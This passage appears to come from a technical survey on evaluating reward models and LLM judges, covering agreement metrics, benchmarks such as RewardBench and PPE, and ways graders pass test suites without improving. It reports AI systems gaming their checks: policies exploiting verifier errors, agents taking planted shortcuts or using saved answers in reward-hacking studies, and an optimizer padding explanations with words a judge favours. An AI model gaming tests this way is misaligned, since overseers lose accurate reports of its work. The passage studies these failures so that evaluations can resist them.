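Tests that accept wrong programs don't always do much damage in training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task). The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. Of the programs they rewarded, 8.82% failed the larger set, and a close review found that about half of those were actually wrong. After 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, with an upper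 bound of 0.75.

The wrong programs seem to have been mistakes the model already made, since the untrained model produced similar ones and they were as common at the start of training as at the end. Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling solutions before training and running both sets of tests on them (rank correlation 0.80). In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, policies could learn to trigger their verifiers' errors. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable policy might still learn to exploit the same gaps.

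## Do pair tests tell you more than overall agreement with human labels?

Pair tests are more informative about which faults a grader misses, while agreement with human labels is more informative about how it performs on a realistic mix of answers. In two small studies that compared the approaches, judges ranked in broadly the same order on pair tests as on agreement with human labels. Neither kind of score reliably predicts how good a policy will be after training.

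### Measures of agreement

The simplest aggregate measure is pairwise accuracy. People mark the better of two answers, and the grader is right if it scores that answer higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which } s(\text{preferred}) > s(\text{rejected})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The calculation is the same as for a detection rate, but the two answers usually differ in many ways at once.

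Raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose people consider 90 of 100 answers sound, and a judge passes all 100 without reading them. It agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. When a judge chooses between two answers in random order, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so an accuracy of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70.

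Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, which can be answers or whole graders. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each of $n$ items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's version counts the pairs of items that the two orderings place in the same order, subtracts the number they place in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs.

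All these measures are limited by the quality of the labels. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the human kappa was 0.920 and the best judge's was 0.753, so judges could still improve. On a set of technical questions, the best judge's kappa was 0.620, higher than the human kappa of 0.562. Labels that noisy can't show much further progress. A valid defect pair mostly avoids this problem, because the tester knows which answer contains the fault.

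### RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The final score is a weighted average of these four sections and a fifth section of older preference datasets, which counts half as much as each of the others.

RewardBench contains some near-minimal pairs. In 984 of its pairs, one answer is a correct program and the other is a buggy version, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens. These pairs make up a third of the pairs in the four main sections, but they count for only half of the reasoning section's score, so their share of the final score is 0.5/4.5, or 11%. A reward model could choose the buggy program every time and still score up to 89%.

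The average also hid models' failures. Starling-RM-34B ranked fifth among the open models in the published table, with 81.4%, but it chose correctly in only 31.3% of 134 pairs in which the wrong answer addresses a similar but different request. These pairs isolate one type of failure, though they aren't minimal.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder. For most of the 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real users. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

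The ties domain resembles a defect test combined with an invariance test. It includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third benchmark, PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). One part contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, each with 32 answers sampled from one model. The wrong answers contain mistakes the model made without being told to.

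### How a defect disappears in an average

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and in 20 of them the worse answer's only flaw is an invented source. Two graders do equally well on the other 980.

| Grader | Invented source (20 pairs) | Other pairs (980) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 right | 882 right | 88.2% |
| B | 20 right | 882 right | 90.2% |

A never detects the defect and B always does, but their overall scores differ by only 2 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and the margin for the difference between two independent scores is about 2.7 points.

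McNemar's test is a better way to compare the graders because both judged the same pairs. Its result depends on whether their other mistakes overlap. If both graders fail on the same 98 of the other pairs, they differ only on the 20 pairs that B gets right and A gets wrong, and the p-value is about 0.000002. If their other mistakes are independent, B alone is right on about 108 pairs and A alone on about 88, and the p-value is about 0.15. Even the first result would show only that B is better, without identifying what kind of mistake A makes.

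An overall score is a weighted average, so a defect in 2% of the pairs can move the gap by at most 2 points, however serious it is. That share is also a poor guide to the harm the defect could do in training. If grader A gives higher scores to answers with invented sources, a policy trained on those scores could learn to include invented sources in most of its answers.

Labelling the benchmark's pairs by defect would show that B gets all 20 pairs for this defect right and the other grader gets none. But 20 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and B's true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A tester can lower that bound by writing more pairs for this defect.

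### Do pair tests and human labels rank judges alike?

Overall accuracy sometimes predicts a specific weakness well. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges for position bias by measuring how often they changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The judges that were more accurate on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, changed their verdicts much less often (correlation −0.957). Yet MiniMax-M2.7, which had the highest accuracy on PandaLM, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar. Accuracy was a good guide to which judges had less position bias, but the swap test was needed to measure how much each judge had.

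Delcourt and colleagues compared pair tests with human assessment more directly in their study of software diagrams. They made six judges by giving each of three LLMs a brief prompt and a more detailed one. They tested the judges on planted faults and also had people check all 428 complaints the judges made about ten unaltered diagrams. The table shows the results by LLM and prompt.

| Judges | Complaints that people upheld | Planted faults detected |
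|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 31.6% | 73.4% |
| All three, detailed prompt | 48.6% | 87.0% |
| All three, brief prompt | 26.9% | 77.7% |

Both measures favour the same LLM and the same prompt. Across the six judges, the two measures had a correlation of 0.62, and they agreed on which judge was better in 11 of the 15 possible comparisons (a Kendall correlation of 0.47). But with only six judges, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from about −0.4 to 0.95, even if the judges were independent.

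Some disagreement is expected, because the first measure doesn't count missed faults and the second doesn't count false complaints. GPT-5-mini's many false complaints count against it only on the first measure and probably help it on the second.

The human assessments were also uncertain. Two annotators checked each complaint and at first agreed on only 65% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like kappa, was 0.32. Another annotator settled the disputes, but with labels this subjective, some of the four mismatched comparisons may be due to the human labels.

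Ludwick and Hsiao ran a larger comparison between SANE, their generator of tests tailored to each judge, and the Judge Reliability Harness described earlier, which uses a fixed library of test recipes. In SANE, an AI agent reads a judge's instructions, code and some sample inputs, lists the abilities the judge needs, and writes recipes to test each one. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 source examples, with no human review.

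The generated tests covered five judges, which assessed faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. The table counts a recipe once for each judge it was meant to test.

| Stage | SANE | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that suited the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Recipes with mostly valid test cases | 77 | 21 |
| Recipes that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |

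SANE's advantage over the fixed library was that it produced many more recipes with mostly valid cases. A smaller share of them exposed a fault, 40% compared with 48% for the library. The library's 25 such recipes were really seven recipes applied to several judges, and they exposed nothing in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. The advantage shrinks if all ten sampled cases must be valid. Eight of SANE's 22 remaining recipes exposed a fault, compared with seven of the library's 14.

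On a separate benchmark with human labels, the toxicity judge scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 80% of the time. That figure doesn't show which kinds of toxicity the judge misses. SANE's pair tests exposed faults in specific abilities, which a developer could try to fix.

Ludwick and Hsiao then tested whether the two suites rank judges as human labels do. They ran eleven LLMs as faithfulness judges on both suites and on 777 human-labeled examples from FaithBench. The LLMs' ranking by SANE pass rate was close to their FaithBench ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.852, but the correlation for the fixed library was only 0.100. The fixed library gave similarly high pass rates to LLMs that did quite differently on FaithBench, while SANE's pass rates covered a range almost three times as wide.

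Part of this difference could come from sample size. The comparison used 165 valid cases from SANE and only 55 from the fixed library. At a pass rate of 90%, the margins of error are about 5 and 8 points, so the fixed library would rank similar LLMs less reliably even if its recipes were just as good. Using 55 cases from each would be a fairer test. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 11 LLMs, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.5 to 0.96 and −0.5 to 0.7.

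The study is also limited because it used GPT-5.2 to determine which cases were valid, without a human check, and because its ranking test covered only faithfulness. Ludwick and Hsiao chose that criterion because both suites could test it and a benchmark with human labels was available.

A high correlation is useful mainly because it could save the cost of human labels. If developers only want to know which judge is best, they learn nothing new from a suite that reproduces the human ranking. The results for each recipe provide the additional information. A suite with a low correlation isn't necessarily bad, since it may measure something the labels don't cover. For instance, the edits in reWordBench changed which reward model came first.

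### Which measure predicts the trained policy?

In 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine leading reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model chose preferred and rejected answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained one copy on those pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies. Copies trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to do worse. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

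Accuracy on PPE's human votes was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Reward models' scores in their weaker categories predicted even better than their averages, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, which is also a reason to report a grader's lowest detection rate across defect types. Another aggregate measure, how well a reward model ranked 20 language models, had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can rank whole models correctly while misjudging many individual answers.

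These results are now mainly of historical interest. The nine reward models are old, and they are too few and too similar to show much about how useful RewardBench is in general.

Malik and colleagues found that the answer depends on how developers use the reward model. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 saved answers. The models' RewardBench 2 scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy averaged 54.1 on their tests before training.

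| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Choosing among 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

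The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at choosing among finished answers, but they barely improved the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. Both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet that difference mattered more than a 19-point range in benchmark scores among the nine well-matched reward models. The best policy came from a reward model that scored just 55.6. The benchmark did identify the three poor reward models, which Malik and colleagues had trained on reversed preferences. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the high-scoring one directly.

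A more controlled benchmark would have led to the same mistake. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, the three Llama-based reward models scored between 70.1% and 71.2%, higher than the nine well-matched ones, which scored between 65.9% and 69.1%. Across all 17 models, RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.96 with RewardBench 2 scores, although the deliberately poor models probably inflate that figure. Whether a reward model suits a particular policy seems to depend on more than its ability to recognize better answers.

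*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that a grader is right for the right reason. It compared two judges that explain their choices, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored less than a point apart on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

The soundness of the explanations differed much more than the accuracy did. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, a judge might correctly choose the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

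Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reason was sound too. This stricter score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of that gap depends on one judge, RRM-32B. The published results for the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them. The stricter score still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

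A pair test has the advantage of not relying on the judge's explanation, which may not describe what determined the choice. If removing bullet points from a response reverses the verdict, they were part of the cause.

Other work also finds that ordinary accuracy is an unreliable predictor. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores reflect overall reward model quality, but that vulnerability to reward hacking affects the trained policy more. A policy trained with its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answer length much steadier. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), three benchmarks of personal preferences had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with results from answer selection and PPO.

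Accuracy treats every wrong ordering as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm in training and some even help. Its alternative measures account for how harmful each error is. They usually predict the trained policy better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. The same criticism applies to a detection rate, which counts every miss equally, whether or not the policy could learn to exploit it.

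There is only weak evidence that pair tests predict trained policies better than overall agreement does. RM-Bench and Reward Auditor each reported some link between pair-test results and trained policies, but their experiments were small or narrow. HERALD trained only one policy with its repaired reward and one without it. None of these studies trained policies with many different graders and compared how well planted defects and overall agreement predicted the results.

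### What aggregate figures show that pairs cannot

The tester chooses how many cases of each fault to include in a pair suite, and these planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Frick and colleagues avoided planted errors for this reason. Malik and colleagues found some support for this concern when building the factuality questions for RewardBench 2. They took some wrong answers from models answering normally and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models had the most difficulty when all the wrong answers were natural. A detection rate for planted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model detects natural ones, even if every pair is valid.

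Overall agreement with human labels can reflect how often each kind of mistake occurs in real use, but only if the labeled data resemble the answers the grader will score. Chatbot Arena votes come from real conversations, so common mistakes affect the agreement figure more than rare ones.

Human choices between complete answers also show how people weigh one quality against another. Suppose one answer to the train question gives the correct time with no explanation, and another explains every step clearly but gives a time one minute late. Minimal pairs can show whether a grader penalizes the wrong time and the missing explanation, but not how much each should count. A grader could pass both tests and still score the wrong answer higher because it gives too much weight to explanations.

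Accuracy benchmarks can't always settle such cases either. In the precise-instruction domain of RewardBench 2, it wasn't clear whether a poor answer that follows an instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, is better than a good answer that ignores it. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. This makes the right choice clearer, but it removes the trade-off between quality and following the instruction, which PPE's human votes still include.

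Finally, comparing a grader with human labels can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. If people mark down answers that flatter them and a grader doesn't, its agreement with people will fall even if no tester has written a pair about flattery. But the lower score won't identify the cause, and a rare fault will barely change the score. A high score doesn't rule out such faults either. For example, an automated search uncovered biases in a reward model from the family that leads RewardBench 2.

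## How can a grader pass the suite without improving?

A grader's score on a suite can rise while its ability to catch faults in new answers stays the same. Test pairs may leak into its training data. Its training pairs may come from the same perturbation operators as the test pairs. The grader may learn to recognize edited text. Or developers may adjust a judge's prompt until it happens to fit one suite. The table illustrates each route with the train question, where 15:45 is right and 15:35 is wrong.

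| Route | How the grader passes | A change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked pairs | It saw this exact pair in training. | Shorten the journey to 85 minutes, so that 15:35 becomes right. |
| Same operators | It saw thousands of answers with a time moved ten minutes earlier. | Delete the arrival time instead. |
| Recognizable edits | The rewriter adds "around" to every faulty answer, and the grader marks down "around". | Put the sound answer through the rewriter too. |
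| Repeated tuning | The developer tried 20 prompts and kept the one with the best score. | Make new pairs in the same way. |

The second route differs from the others because the grader does improve at catching shifted times. Its score is misleading only as evidence that the grader catches other faults.

### Leaked pairs

Deleting exact copies of the test pairs from the training data doesn't fully prevent leaks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that paraphrased test items get past filters that match strings. Test pairs can also leak through training pairs that share an answer with them. If developers make ten faulty answers from one sound answer and train the grader on five of the resulting pairs, it can recognize the sound answer in the other five. Developers should therefore split the data by prompt, not by pair.

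Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having seen it:

$$\text{memorization} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

$P(\text{right})$ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the human preference. If that probability is 95% when the pair is in the training data and 60% when it isn't, memorization is 35 percentage points. To estimate both probabilities, the same small reward model was trained on 25 subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five.

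Verhoeven and colleagues found that the stronger a person's preference, the better the reward model did on that pair after training on it, but strong preferences helped much less with held-out pairs. This is nearly the reverse of what a reward model should do, which is to learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize the hard exceptions. The model also memorized accidents of data collection. In one dataset, answers came from 21 language models, and which model wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of memorization. In the other, much of the effect came from people who had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

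The study used ordinary preference pairs and mostly a one-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how readily a large grader memorizes minimal pairs. But it suggests that new prompts alone are a weak test if the same language models wrote the training and test answers. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or answering models. They also point to RewardBench 2, where scores dropped after its creators removed prompts similar to common training data. That benchmark is also harder in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to leakage.

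### Training on the same kinds of edit

The best evidence on the second route comes from classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and He sorted crowd workers' edits into six types and trained the language model RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half original and half edited. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

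| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

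Training on replaced words raised accuracy on that type by 4.5 points and lowered it on the other five. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points but raised it on deletions, which are the same edit in reverse. Training on phrase replacement transferred better, probably because it is a broad category that overlaps with the others. Some of these averages varied by several points between runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

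Transfer was better in a second dataset, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on all five edit types tested, by 11.6 points on replaced words but only 1.7 on negation. Training on one edit type can therefore produce some general improvement, though the score on that type will usually overstate it.

Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple linear model. Suppose two features of an answer really do indicate quality, such as the right time and sound working, and a third, such as length, is irrelevant. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, and in the original data the second feature, $x_2$, averages $y\mu_2$. An edit to the time reverses the label and leaves the working alone. Over the originals and their edited copies together, the link between the working and the label is:

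$$\text{average of } y\,x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_2) = 0$$

The classifier therefore learns to ignore both the working and length. Ignoring length is the intended benefit of such edits, but the data contain nothing to distinguish useful unedited features from useless ones. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the useful signal, the classifier performs worse than one trained without edits.

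The argument applies only partly to reward models. A reward model learns from the difference between two answers, and a feature that is the same in both contributes nothing to that difference. Minimal pairs that leave the working unedited therefore teach the model nothing about the working, but they don't push the weight on it towards zero. The model can still learn about the working from ordinary preference pairs in the same training set.

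Using a wider variety of edits helps. When Joshi and He added edit types one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Adding more edits from the same crowd workers was much less useful, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data worked better than edited data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, reached a similar result with all the edit types mixed together. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited examples, and it did no better on a dataset with more varied sources than when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. It did do better than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data. If editing an example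 takes as long as writing one, the money is better spent on new examples.

### Reward models trained on edited pairs

Two recent methods for reward models look more successful. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, has a language model list the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy. The model then rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one quality, or a bad answer to make it better. Crome also shows the reward model pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains it to score them equally. In the train example, 15:45 should beat 15:35 under the train question, but the two should tie if the question is about the capital of Peru. For a difference in reward of $\Delta$, the loss on a tie is:

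$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to turn a difference into a probability. The loss is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero.

A pairwise model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% after standard training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that mixes in answers to other questions. On reWordBench, the suite of 28 harmless transformations described earlier, it scored about 73%, compared with 60% after standard training and 65% with RRM. The reWordBench data weren't public, so the researchers rebuilt the suite from its description.

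Overlap between the training edits and the tests probably explains little of this for most of reWordBench. An earlier version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's transformations, which include added quotation marks, typing errors and simple ciphers. Crome trains on none of these. Paraphrasing is the closest match, since Crome's rewrites also change the wording. But a version trained only on the better and worse rewrites already beat RRM by 9.2 points on reWordBench, and adding paraphrases marked as ties raised the lead only to 9.9. This agrees with reWordBench's finding that training on paraphrases can help with other edits.

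The gain was uneven, though. Three of the 23 transformations account for more than half of it, and on one that appends code, Crome's accuracy was 31 points lower than RRM's. Crome also lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the transformations, almost as much as RRM, which lost 21.5%. Crome seems to have improved more in overall accuracy than in robustness to the transformations.

Overlap is a larger concern in the test of length bias. When the right answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome chose correctly 83.1% of the time and RRM 68.6%. But the published examples of Crome's training edits include an answer made more concise and marked as better, so the reward model was directly trained to prefer shorter answers.

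Crome had a smaller lead over RRM on RewardBench 2, which wasn't built from edits like Crome's, scoring 63.6% to RRM's 62.0%. Crome was 9.5 points better on factuality but more than 4 points worse on both maths and precise instructions. Srivastava and colleagues could have tested transfer between defects directly by leaving one quality out of the training edits and then planting faults of that kind, but they didn't.

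The second method, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses fixed rules to edit the better answer by stripping its Markdown, shortening it, flattening its tone or removing repetition. During training, it measures how much each edit changes that answer's margin over the worse one. A large change means the reward model is probably relying on style for that pair, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight.

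Two of DynaCF's four general types of edit change length and Markdown, the same features that RM-Bench varies. The table shows DynaCF's results with two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard | RM-Bench normal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard training | 41.3% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| 4B, DynaCF | 50.0% | 78.2% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| 8B, standard training | 49.8% | 76.6% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
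| 8B, DynaCF | 54.4% | 78.0% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

The largest gains are on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The smaller model also improved on normal comparisons, where the styles match, and on the other two benchmarks, so it probably got better at judging content. The larger model gained 4.6 points on hard comparisons but only 0.1 points on RewardBench 2, so someone who looked only at the hard comparisons would greatly overestimate its improvement. Removing the length and Markdown rules and rerunning RM-Bench would show how much of the gain depends on the overlap, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

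DynaCF uses its edited answers only to measure sensitivity. When the researchers also trained on them as preference pairs, the smaller model's RM-Bench average fell from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% with more weight on the edited pairs. All three figures are above the 69.0% from standard training. The drops are small, but they suggest that edited pairs can be more useful for diagnosis than for extra training.

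### Recognizing edited text

In most defect suites, only the faulty answer has been edited. If a language model did the editing, it may have left traces such as a hedge, a favourite phrase or a slightly longer sentence. A grader that has seen enough of these pairs can learn to score answers with these traces lower without checking any facts.

SNLI and similar datasets of sentence pairs had this problem years ago. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored as much as 35 points above chance. For example, words such as "no" and "never" often marked a contradiction.

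Training on minimal edits can make a model rely more on superficial cues, such as treating negation words as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that negation words were even more closely tied to contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On test sentences designed to break this link, training on the edited data gave 49.6% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness, and in their test, training on the full edited set gave worse results than training on the originals alone.

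Direct evidence that a grader has passed a defect suite in this way is harder to find. But the memorization study found that reward models are sensitive to who wrote an answer, and the classifier described earlier that detected GPT-4o's paraphrases did much worse on Claude's. The risk is greatest when the same language model edits both the training pairs and the test pairs.

### Tuning a judge against one suite

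An LLM judge can overfit without any training. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for a judge and tests each on the same 100 defect pairs. If every prompt has a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of 4 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

If the errors are independent, the best of 20 such results will average about 87.5%. On new pairs, the chosen prompt will go back to 80%. In practice, different prompts for the same judge tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of tuning.

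Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a gap of this kind. The judge rated the quality of code in software directories from 1 to 5. After it was tuned on 15 directories, its scores exactly matched those of human experts on 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it matched 51.9%. If its results on the original 15 did not change, it matched the experts on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

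A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but overfitting may not explain all of it. Human experts scored only the original 15 directories. A language model calibrated to those scores labelled the other 39, so some of the disagreement could come from labelling errors.

Wahi then tried six versions of the judge's prompt on the 54 directories. Four rewrites of the rubric produced no improvement. Asking for the explanation before the score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, which Wahi presents as the one reliable improvement. Even if no other results changed, the p-value would be 0.063, and this was the best of several attempts on the same data. The change may well help, but it needs a test on new directories.

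Automatic tuning can exploit the scoring as well as the examples. In an early version of Wahi's system, a second model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software gave everything a score of 3. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder. A few defect pairs would have exposed the failure, because both items in each pair would have scored 3.

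Measures that read a judge's explanation can also be gamed. Wahi's optimizer led a contract-review agent to fill its explanations with words the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely than before. A suite that credits a judge for naming the planted fault could reward the same trick.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest clue a grader can exploit is that only the faulty answer has been through the rewriter. Rewriting both members of a pair, as RATE does with its double rewrites, removes this clue but doubles the amount of text to generate.

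Testers can also include repairs, so that signs of editing don't always mark the worse answer. For example, the tester starts with an answer that wrongly says 15:35 and corrects it to 15:45, which makes the edited answer the better one. In a suite with equal numbers of planted and repaired faults, a grader that always marks down edited text scores 50%. Crome's training data include both kinds of edit. Repaired pairs need more careful checking, because the rewriter may fix other faults too.

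To check for remaining traces, a tester can train a simple classifier to pick the faulty answer without seeing the prompt. Accuracy above 50% is a warning but not proof of a problem, because some faults are visible without the prompt. For example, "a journey of 95 hours" looks wrong for a local train whatever the question was. The cleanest test reuses the earlier method of pairing the same two answers with two prompts, one giving a 95-minute journey and the other an 85-minute journey. Each answer is then correct once and faulty once, so a classifier that can't see the prompt can't beat 50%. This works only for faults that depend on the prompt, not for clumsy writing or self-contradiction.

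Fresh pairs deal with leaks and repeated tuning. For the train question, a program can pick a new departure time and journey and calculate both answers. Pairs in ordinary prose take more work. If only 57% of generated cases are valid, as with Ludwick and Hsiao's generator, 100 good pairs take about 175 attempts, plus checking. New pairs may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so developers should run both the old and new graders on them. New pairs made with the old operators don't address the second route.

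A hidden set helps only if developers use it rarely and learn little each time. Wahi's system reports a single pass rate for the hidden cases and never shows which ones failed. On the largest suite, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi regards this as good evidence of real improvement, but the gain on the hidden set is only two cases. The other hidden sets had four to eight cases, so one case moves the result by 12.5 to 25 points. A hidden set big enough to be useful takes many pairs away from development.

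The answers also have to be inaccessible to whoever tunes the grader, especially if that is an AI agent. Prasad and colleagues asked seven agents to improve a public test score on data with planted shortcuts that would fail on a hidden test. Their judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The agents included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced.

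Wahi suggests adding a few cases that no honest system can pass. The idea came from a contract test that accidentally required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found the saved answers passed all 47 cases, including that one, while the score without file access was 68.1%. A pair suite could do the same by deliberately mislabelling 15:35 as the sound answer in a few pairs. A grader that agrees with those labels has probably seen them. However, if these pairs leak into training data, they teach the wrong preference.

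### A leave-one-family-out test

Holding out whole families of operators is the most direct check on the second route. Suppose a developer has four families of defects and wants to know whether training a reward model on them teaches it to catch defects in general. The developer trains one version on no edited pairs, one on all four families, and four more that each leave out a different family. The table shows invented detection rates on 200 new pairs per family, with each pair from a separate prompt.

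| Family tested | No edited pairs | All four families | The other three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 60% | 95% | 66% |
| Missing content | 70% | 93% | 84% |
| Invented detail | 45% | 90% | 44% |
| Contradiction | 65% | 94% | 78% |
| Average | 60% | 93% | 68% |

Training on all the edit families raises the average by 33 points, but the gain is only 8 points when the tested family is left out of training. The other 25 points depend on training on that kind of edit, so the 33-point gain overstates how much the grader has improved in general.

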